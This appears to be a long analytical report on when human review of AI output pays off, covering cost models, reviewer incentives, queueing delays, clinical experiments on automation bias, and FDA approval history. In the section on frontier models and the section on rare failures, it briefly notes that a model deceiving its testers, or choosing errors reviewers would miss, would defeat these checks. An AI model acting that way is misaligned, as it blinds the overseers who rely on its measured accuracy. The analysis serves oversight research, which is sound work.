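Most human oversight requirements work on a smaller scale than a pause. A person checks one scan, one loan application or one change to a program, and somebody has to decide whether that check is worth its cost. Models of this decision use quantities that an organisation could in principle measure, so they are easier to test than models of superintelligence.

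### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the share of an AI system's answers that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from each error that gets through. Reviewers also overrule some correct answers. Let f be the share of correct answers they overrule and H the harm each time. A review that costs c then pays when

c < p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × H

Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026) gives the same rule in words and adds a deduction for delay. Kovrr sells risk-measurement software, but its main complaint, that the usual version of the rule leaves out d and f, is fair. Each omission makes review look better than it is.

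Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time, each error costs $5,000, a review costs $40, and reviewers never override a correct decision. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors prevents an average of $80 in losses per review, twice what the review costs. One who catches 30% prevents only $30, so the organisation would do better with no review. The break-even catch rate is 40%. Few organisations know whether their reviewers reach it, because they log the number and speed of reviews but not how many errors reviewers miss.

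If the developer then cuts the error rate to 0.5%, even the good reviewer prevents only $20 of losses. A perfect reviewer would prevent $25, so no amount of training could make the $40 review worthwhile.

Wrong overrides can also make review cost more than it saves. Suppose the good reviewer, working on the 2% system, also overturns one in a hundred correct answers, at a cost of $5,000 each. That loses an average of $49 per review and reduces the benefit to $31, which is less than the review costs, even though the final error rate still falls from 2% to about 1.4%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves the related result that handing a group of cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases.

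All this suggests reviewing only some cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records and looked for the cheapest review policy that would reach a target of 76% correct. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%, but the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases to reach the target and the second needed only 29.6%. Reviewers need a system to indicate which of its answers are doubtful, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it does that.

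People can also check only part of a case. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) ran an experiment with AI reviewers in which each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error counted as 10 hours lost. Making all nine lookups took 27 minutes and caught every error, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts were defective. A single lookup caught 32% of errors, so by the same arithmetic it saves time when more than about 1.6% are defective. The AI reviewers mostly checked everything or nothing, switching near 4.5%, and so skipped partial checks that would have saved time.

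### Rare errors with enormous losses

Now suppose the system has a one-in-a-million chance per case of causing a $10 billion loss, perhaps by letting an attacker into a power grid. The expected loss is $10,000 per case. A $40 review that catches 80% of such failures prevents an expected loss of $8,000, and one that catches only 1% still prevents $100. This failure is 20,000 times rarer than an error in the 2% system, but reviewing for it is worth 100 times as much, so a falling error rate justifies less review only if the worst remaining error would cause an affordable loss.

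Testing can't reliably measure a one-in-a-million chance of failure. A million cases without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as three in a million. They are also consistent with a rate of one in a billion, at which the good reviewer prevents $8 of losses and the review costs more than it saves. Whether review is worth its cost then depends on judgement about how such a failure could happen.

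The organisation paying for the review may also stand to lose much less than the public does. A firm with $10 million in assets can't lose more than $10 million, however much damage it causes. The good reviewer is worth $8 a case to that firm but $8,000 a case to the public as a whole. Such a firm would rationally skip the review, which is a good economic argument for making it compulsory.

### Why alertness costs more as AI improves

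So far the catch rate has been fixed, but it depends on reviewers' effort, which depends on what they gain from it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, modelled this in 2025 and called the result the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li set out a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

The employer can't see how carefully a reviewer checks, only whether the final answer turns out to be right, so it pays a bonus for right answers. A reviewer who approves everything unread still earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. Careful checking earns a bonus the reviewer would otherwise have missed only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer notices. This happens in a share p × d of cases, where p is the AI's error rate and d is the share of errors a careful reviewer catches. If checking takes effort worth e to the reviewer, the bonus must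 be at least e / (p × d) to make checking worthwhile. This minimum grows without limit as the AI's error rate falls towards zero.

Suppose checking a case takes $10 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the employer $5,000:

| AI error rate | Extra chance of a bonus from checking | Bonus needed per correct answer | Loss prevented per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | $125 | $400 |
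| 1% | 0.8% | $1,250 | $40 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | $12,500 | $4 |

The employer pays this bonus on nearly every case, since nearly every answer is right. At a 10% error rate the arrangement is worthwhile. At 1%, the employer would pay about $1,250 for $10 worth of effort that prevents $40 of losses. Yin and colleagues prove that more complex bonus schemes have the same problem as long as pay depends only on accuracy. Their model excludes fines because it doesn't allow pay below zero. In real jobs, the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit partly serves the purpose of a fine, as does professional pride, though the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns in a summary that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

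According to the same summary, a rational organisation may then do one of three things, even where a person and an AI together would give the best results:

- limit or delay its use of the more advanced AI;
- rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures;
- choose a less reliable AI, because its errors keep people checking.

A law that requires a human in the loop forbids the second choice, but a company can get much the same result by employing a reviewer who doesn't check the AI's output. The counterintuitive third choice resembles an earlier result in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), which found that an employer who wants human effort may invest less in the AI's reliability.

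Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the employer inserts a known mistake into 5% of cases and pays $250 for each one caught, checking earns the reviewer $10 a case on average, which is exactly what the effort is worth. The cost stays the same however good the AI becomes. The employer can also use planted errors to measure the catch rate, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. Planted errors work only if reviewers can't tell them from real mistakes without doing the check. That is feasible for misread invoices, since the employer can reuse old ones, but much harder for a kind of failure nobody has seen yet.

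Reviewers may also misjudge how good the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show that a larger AI always improves joint performance in their model if people judge its abilities correctly. If people overrate it, they reduce their own effort so much that a larger AI can make joint performance worse. Reviewers' skills also fade. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models reviewers who learn from handling the AI's failures. It calculates that radiologists working with a very good AI would have to handle more than nine in ten cases without decisive machine input to keep their unaided skills. That would remove most of the labour saving.

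### The limit on speed

Review also takes time, and its share of the total grows as everything else speeds up. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described computers working in parallel, gives the size of the effect. If approval takes a share h of a research cycle and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a 100-day cycle includes 10 days of human approval. If AI makes the other 90 days' work 20 times faster, that work takes 4.5 days and the whole cycle takes 14.5, which is about 6.9 times faster. Approval grows from a tenth of the cycle to more than two thirds. Even with infinitely fast AI, the cycle would take 10 days, so the speedup can't exceed 10 times. Halving the approval time while AI stays 20 times faster would shorten the cycle to 9.5 days, less than infinitely fast AI could achieve with approval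 unchanged.

AI companies expect to reach this limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become "the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. How much AI research the models already lead is a separate empirical question.

How much review slows the cycle depends on how long the other stages take. In the example, abolishing approval would make the accelerated cycle about three times faster. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that researchers can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Suppose such experiments fill 30 of the 100 days and nobody can speed them up. The cycle then takes 43 days with approval and 33 without, so abolishing approval makes it only 30% faster. Blaming review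 for slow progress therefore requires evidence that review is the slowest remaining stage.

Economists usually allow some substitution between tasks, so abundant machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the resulting limit on output. If a tenth of research tasks stay human, unlimited computing power raises output tenfold when no substitution is possible, and a hundredfold at a moderate level of substitution (an elasticity of 0.5). The tenfold figure is the better guide for a legally required approval, because extra computing power cannot replace a human signature.

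A developer can still get around the limit by having each approval cover more work. Reviewers who once signed off on each experiment might sign off on a month of experiments at a time. This lowers the cost of review per experiment, but it also makes reviewers less likely to notice which one went wrong.

### Working time and queueing time

The 10 days of approval in that example might consist of one day's reading and nine days in a pile. The reading is working time, which the reviewer's employer pays for. The rest is queueing time, which costs the employer nothing directly but holds up the patient or the project. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for it:

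average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average time per case

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy and v measures how much cases vary in length. Suppose a case takes an hour on average and v is 1. If the reviewer is busy half the time, the average wait before review is an hour. At 80% busy the wait is 4 hours, at 90% it is 9, and at 95% it is 19. Adding a second reviewer to the 90% queue and splitting the cases at random cuts the wait from 9 hours to about 50 minutes. Approval is quick because both reviewers are then idle more than half the time, although this looks wasteful in a budget.

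The wait also grows with v, so AI can lengthen a queue even when it saves work. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, doing a case by hand takes about an hour. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that later takes hours to repair. Using AI still takes less human time on average, 51 minutes per case. Yet when cases arrive every two hours, the average wait is 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because the occasional long repair delays all the cases behind it. AI shortens the wait only when cases arrive faster than about three every four hours.

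Queues reduce the quality of review too. When other cases are waiting, each extra minute of checking delays all of them, so a sensible reviewer checks only the riskier drafts. In another of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, so a reviewer who is neither lazy nor biased goes from checking any draft with more than an 11% chance of error to checking only those above 33%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites some real-world evidence for this pattern from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones.

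With a human on the loop, a long queue can make review useless. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for review with the time during which people can still undo an action. If an agent's bank transfer becomes final after an hour and the queue is three hours long, the reviewer can only document the loss. A rule that requires human review without setting a staffing level or a maximum load per reviewer therefore doesn't ensure that reviews happen in time.

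### Where the assumptions fail for frontier models

The break-even rule needs a known error rate. A hospital can estimate one for a head-CT tool from later scans. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and it may be replaced before anyone has measured its errors in most of them. If a model can deceive its testers, the measured error rate will also be too low. Estimates of the catch rate are unreliable for the same reason, since spotting ordinary planted mistakes is poor evidence that a reviewer would spot deliberate concealment.

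Simple versions of these models also assume that errors are independent, so mistakes arrive one at a time and a second check catches much of what the first missed. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors independently will together catch 96%, but if both miss the same errors, they still catch only 80% and cost twice as much as one reviewer. Such overlap is a real danger when an AI monitor checks a system built on the same underlying model. Bauer includes this overlap in his model because it makes failures harder to establish. Copies of one model can also fail together, sending reviewers a month's worth of alarms in an afternoon.

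When many cases share an error, finding one instance can expose the rest. If a flaw affects 1,000 cases, and reviewers examine a random 1% of all cases and catch 80% of the flawed ones they see, they will almost certainly find it. Sampling takes far less reviewer time than approving every case, but it works only if the organisation can tolerate the damage done before reviewers find the flaw.

That depends on the last assumption, that losses are reversible, or at least that the organisation can pay for them and carry on. An average over many cases means little if the organisation can't continue after the first serious failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore reserves human review for irreversible, novel or high-impact actions. These are easy to identify in most office work, but harder to identify inside a company that uses its models to build new ones, where deleting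 an unreleased model won't remove a flaw its successor has already inherited.

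## Experiments on people who check AI

Few organisations know how many of an AI system's errors their reviewers catch, or how many of its correct answers the reviewers overrule. Researchers have measured both in controlled experiments, mostly with doctors. In some cases a person and an AI together did better than either alone, while in others the person would have done better without the AI, or the AI without the person.

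### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether physicians notice when a diagnostic AI breaks down. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI that they were told had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that they were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound also didn't match the picture of the heartbeat on the screen, which the researchers intended as an extra clue.

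The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which made one mistake in ten. To score 81%, they must have overruled between about a tenth and a fifth of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught that mistake. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, and they rejected more than half of them. But in the last three blocks they did worse than physicians who classified the same sounds unaided.

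Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

One popular remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the machine's. Half the participants answered first on their own and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Their unaided accuracy stayed about level, so they hadn't become worse at listening. Yet in the last block their final accuracy was 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so its answer could only reinforce a mistake or lead someone to abandon a correct diagnosis. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap may be partly chance, so it is safer to conclude that the remedy didn't help than that it did harm.

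Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians lost confidence in their own diagnoses faster than they lost trust in the AI. That is a reasonable response to being told that a system is 96% accurate, and it shows how an overstated accuracy figure can undermine a reviewer. Other research does find a benefit in forming a view first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes clinicians deferring more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Forming an opinion first may well reduce casual deference, but it offers little protection if the doctor then abandons that opinion.

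The experiment has limits. Of the participants counted as physicians, 37.5% were final-year medical students, although experience didn't affect the results. The AI always got worse over time, so tiredness could explain part of the decline. Participants also couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague.

### Knee scans, where people and AI did better together

In a more encouraging experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked the same 200 knee MRI scans for tears in the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. They read the scans twice, once with an AI's help and once without, in random order and at least 14 days apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and cut the average reading time from 14 seconds to 9.4.

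The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI help to automation bias, because the clinician had been right alone and then changed to the AI's wrong answer. There were 132 such cases in 8,000 readings, compared with 833 in which the AI corrected a clinician's mistake. The share was large mainly because the AI had removed so many other errors.

In the published breakdown, the AI alone was right on about 91% of the readings. The clinicians corrected about 67% of its errors and overruled only about 0.7% of its correct answers, so human review raised accuracy by more than five percentage points. However, on the scans that the AI got wrong, clinicians were less accurate with it (67%) than without it (77%).

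Specialists improved least, from 96.5% to 98.2%, while orthopaedic clinicians without sports-medicine training improved from 79.0% to 95.5%. The less experienced clinicians were also more easily misled by the AI. Yet all 20 participants interviewed denied that it had misled them. Before the test, the researchers had shown participants examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it when its stated confidence was low, but low-confidence answers misled them most often. An employer therefore can't measure automation bias among its staff by asking them, and an on-screen warning is not enough to remove it.

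A mammogram experiment found a much stronger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced readers were less biased by the suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

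These experiments give some idea of how many errors reviewers catch:

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Share of its errors that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 9% | 67% |
| Heart sounds, last block | 100% | 58% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 30% | 46% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced readers | 30% | 25% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 30% | 20% |

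None of these results reaches the 80% assumed for the good reviewer in the earlier cost examples. The tasks differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but a policymaker who assumes a human check will catch most errors needs evidence from the task in question.

Automation bias occurs in hiring as well as in radiology and cardiology. *Check the box!* found it when people assessed job applicants, and the quality of their decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI's recommendations. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, another paper on hiring, cites a standard definition of automation bias that covers both following a wrong recommendation and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Most of these experiments measure how people respond to an explicit answer, so they provide less evidence about what people overlook when the AI flags nothing.

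### Compared with the better of the two

Whether such results count as a success depends on the alternative. If a hospital would otherwise have no AI, the fair comparison is with an unaided clinician. But if a rule requires a person to oversee a system that could act alone, the person and the AI together have to do better than the AI alone, at least on the errors that matter.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

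Relative skill made the biggest difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues shows this with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
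|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. Human review is therefore least useful for accuracy where AI outperforms people, which is often where AI's benefits are greatest.

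Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy in decisions, where people chose from fixed options, but did better when creating something such as a text or an image. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. The 2024 result is therefore mainly about people approving or changing a machine's answer, which many oversight rules also require.

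The systems in those studies were mostly older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Their October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most studies never tested the AI alone. The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't show that people are getting worse at working with AI.

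Dividing the labour was associated with better results in the new analysis. But the studies differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues say controlled experiments are needed to establish the cause. The pipeline's accuracy is also uncertain, since the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each step.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that the original experiments gave people little chance to learn. It reanalysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found tentative evidence of better performance where participants learned whether their answers had been correct. AI explanations were associated with better teamwork when people also received this feedback, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. That seems plausible, because without feedback a convincing explanation of a wrong answer looks just like one of a right answer.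 But the reanalysis compares different studies, so it can't show that adding feedback would have changed the results of any of them.

### When doctors ignore good advice

Reviewers can also accept too little of an AI's output, which is the opposite of automation bias. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a keynote talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy. Yet seeing its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it less weight than it deserved. Rajpurkar calls this tendency automation neglect.

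Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, which used 200 heart ultrasound scans, half from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI identified all 100 severe cases, but its help didn't improve the rate of diagnosis among the five cardiologists who read the scans with and without it. With the AI, they agreed with each other more, finished faster and referred more patients for further investigation, so some missed diagnoses might have come to light later. One author works for Echo IQ, a company that develops such software. With only five readers, the study also provides little evidence about cardiologists in general.

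*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases using conventional resources, either alone or with a language model. Access to the model didn't significantly improve their reasoning scores, although the model did well by itself. A doctor has to decide when to consult the model, what to ask it and whether to believe the answer, and a mistake at any of these steps can lose the model's advantage.

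When accuracy on a defined task is the only goal, these trials weaken the case for requiring a doctor's approval. They don't show that the AI could have run the clinic, because researchers had already selected the cases and assembled the information. A model that diagnoses written cases well may not be able to take a history from a frightened patient.

AI assistance does help in many other studies. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies in which clinicians looked for cancer on medical images. With AI, they identified 79% of the cancers rather than 66% and cleared 87% of the cancer-free cases rather than 82%, though the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. In a trial called AI ECHO INSIGHT, cardiologists checked draft reports of heart ultrasounds but couldn't tell whether an AI or a person had written them.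 Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports that the AI's drafts were no worse than people's and might save about half the reading time. Hiding a draft's origin also removes a reviewer's reason to trust or distrust it because a machine wrote it.

### Sharing the work in breast screening

The best evidence for dividing work between AI and people comes from Sweden, where two radiologists ordinarily read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this double reading with a system in which AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

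The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the examinations at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk. A person therefore still read every mammogram, but the second reader read only the cases most likely to contain cancer.

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%, which implies that only about one woman in nine had two readers. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, with no significant rise in false alarms. This improves both safety and speed for a screening service short of radiologists.

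Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so finding more isn't necessarily better. Researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, as summarised by HealthDay (2026). The AI-supported rate met the trial's requirement that it be no worse than the ordinary rate by more than a set margin.

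The 12% fall in interval cancers, roughly 82 cases against 93, wasn't statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. For every seven extra cancers that screening found, there was about one fewer interval cancer. The other six might have surfaced at a later screening or never caused any trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes an optimistic view of the extra cancers because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose by 6.7 percentage points, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. These results are good, but they are not yet evidence of fewer deaths.

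MASAI compared AI plus people with people alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to measuring that. One radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. The human reader seems to have added something, although the margins of error overlap. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results, and examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists hadn't picked them out. This arrangement may work where the heart-sound remedy failed, because a radiologist can't quietly drop a correct first opinion and a disagreement leads to a discussion.

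Other countries have had similar results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in Denmark, AI-assisted reading found one more cancer per 1,000 women, cut reading work by 33.5% and led to 20.5% fewer women being called back for further tests. Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting for EDITH, a much larger trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

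### What makes a human check work

A reviewer's skill matters, but so does the AI's error rate. Checking raises accuracy only when the errors people correct outnumber the correct answers they spoil, which is the earlier break-even rule with the costs left out:

p × d > (1 − p) × f

The clinicians in the knee study caught about 67% of the AI's errors (d) and overruled about 0.7% of its correct answers (f). If both rates stayed the same, the clinicians would improve on any AI with an error rate (p) above about 1%. With a more accurate AI, they would lower overall accuracy, even though they caught two thirds of its errors. In practice, d would probably fall too, as the contracting paradox predicts.

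It also helps if the AI indicates which answers are doubtful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People paired with the AIs that did this better were more likely to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's. In the 2024 meta-analysis, adding a confidence figure made no significant difference, perhaps because many such figures don't reliably show when a system is wrong.

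A designer can also hide advice that is likely to mislead. In a simulation based on their existing answers, the knee researchers estimated that withholding the AI's answer on 16 doubtful scans would have prevented 42% of the misleading cases and lost only 3% of the corrections. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also a simulation, found that hiding weak advice helped when the person was better than the AI, but showing all advice was preferable when the AI was better.

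Rajpurkar proposes going further by letting AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when unsure. This would shorten the wait for routine results and save reviewers' attention for harder cases, but the AI can be confident and wrong. In the knee simulation, removing the AI's doubtful answers still left 77 of the 132 misleading cases, because the AI had answered those with more certainty. Under Rajpurkar's proposal, such cases might get no human review. MASAI kept one reader on every mammogram, which took more time but left a chance of catching these mistakes.

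Time pressure makes all of this harder. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay a recording as often as they liked, which a busy clinician may not be able to do. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that the reviews it examined mostly recommended ways to help people who check AI, such as training, explanations and clearer interfaces, without assessing whether they worked.

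Comparing the AI's output with confirmed diagnoses would have made the heart-sound failure easy to detect. If the AI really had been 96% accurate, the chance of four or more errors in ten cases would have been less than one in 2,000, so anyone making that comparison would have had good reason to stop using it after the second block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving hospitals and developers more responsibility for this kind of monitoring, which only works where the correct answer eventually becomes known.

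### Rare and severe failures

An experiment with 40 heart sounds can't measure how people respond to a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Researchers make errors common to observe enough of them, but this gives participants more reason to be suspicious than they would have at work. The catch rates in the table may therefore be too high for rare errors. They could also be too low for severe ones, since an absurd or alarming output is easier to notice than a faint murmur the AI missed.

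Larger trials only partly solve this problem. The knee study had 8,000 readings but only 200 different scans, so it sampled few of the ways the AI could go wrong. Even MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, was too small to show whether interval cancers had fallen by 12%. A failure a thousand times rarer than an interval cancer would probably not have appeared in it.

Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. A reviewer who prevents one catastrophe but wrongly changes ten easy answers therefore scores worse than one who fixes many small errors but misses the catastrophic one. The meta-analyses' finding that humans often reduce an AI's accuracy doesn't show that removing human reviewers would be safe.

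None of these experiments involved an AI that was trying to deceive its reviewer. A deceptive system might choose the errors that physicians would find hardest to spot, but the heart-sound researchers didn't try to do this when they chose which recommendations to falsify.

Short laboratory experiments can't reproduce the effects of working with a reliable AI for months, which may increase people's trust in it and weaken their unaided skills. Reviewers at work also face consequences that participants in experiments don't. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Doctors might therefore accept doubtful recommendations in a hospital even if they would reject them in an experiment.

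## Evidence from medicine: approvals, pilots and delayed treatments

Medicine has long experience with real reviews, in which patients can go without treatment while a reviewer decides. Laboratory experiments last only a few hours or weeks, and nobody in them faces that risk. For decades, companies have needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, and economists have tried to compare the deaths this requirement prevents with the deaths it causes. AI systems that treat patients are much newer, so there is less evidence about them.

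### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a good one from people who need it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, became famous for refusing in the early 1960s to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

A late approval can also kill many people, but nobody can identify them. If a heart drug that could have gone on sale in January is delayed until June, some patients will have died that spring because they couldn't get it, and their records will list only heart disease as the cause. Doctors report side effects to the FDA, but nobody files a report about a drug the patient couldn't get. Officials therefore get more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one, which gives them a reason to ask for another study. Drug companies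 and patient groups push for faster approval, so it isn't obvious which mistake a regulator will make more often.

### Faster review under user fees

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire reviewers, and in return it eventually promised to decide on most new drugs within six to ten months. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion, of which patients received $7 billion to $20 billion and companies the rest. At $100,000 for a year of life, the total equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. The paper estimated that the nine drugs withdrawn for safety reasons between 1998 and 2005 caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years.

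Philipson and colleagues estimated those gains by converting the monetary value of earlier access into years of life, rather than by counting people who lived longer. The total therefore includes company profits. Without them, the gain falls to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years, which is still more than the estimated loss.

The estimate of harm is much shakier, because it depends on side effects that people chose to report. One of the nine drugs was the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 until 2004 and withdrew because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The voluntary reports implied 1,349 deaths. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues instead compared patients in a large Californian health plan, and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease nationwide. If 44% of those were fatal, 39,000 to 62,000 people died. Applying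 the 16 years of life that Philipson and colleagues assumed each death cost reverses the result:

| Estimate | Life-years |
|---|---|
| Gain from faster review, including company profits | 140,000 to 310,000 |
| Gain to patients alone | 70,000 to 200,000 |
| Loss from all nine withdrawn drugs, using voluntary reports | at most 56,000 |
| Loss from Vioxx alone, using the health-plan data | 630,000 to 1,000,000 |

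An FDA official objected that the estimate of these deaths came from a mathematical model, and the national figure does extrapolate from one health plan. A bigger problem is that faster review may not have caused the Vioxx disaster, since a reviewer with another year might have approved the drug anyway. If profits count as a benefit, faster review still did more good than harm if it caused less than about 14% of the Vioxx harm, and more harm than good if it caused over about half. Between those shares, the answer depends on which estimates one believes. One disaster in seven years is also too little evidence to predict whether the next will come in five years or fifty.

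Deadlines may affect how carefully people review. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. This may be because difficult applications take longer, but it is also plausible that reviewers rushed. If they did, hiring more reviewers is a safer way to save time than giving the same staff an earlier deadline.

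### What fills seven or eight years

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that drug regulation is about to become a serious obstacle. He wants binding safety rules for the most advanced models but worries that regulators will be too slow to approve treatments that these models help invent. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. AI could multiply the number of candidates, which Amodei thinks will "simply jam or overload this system" without reform.

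The FDA's final review takes six to ten months, roughly 7% to 11% of those years, so by Amdahl's law abolishing it would make the whole process only about 1.1 times as fast. Most of the remaining time goes on the tests that regulators require, especially clinical trials. Any rule that demanded evidence would take some of that time, because researchers have to find patients, treat them and wait to see what happens.

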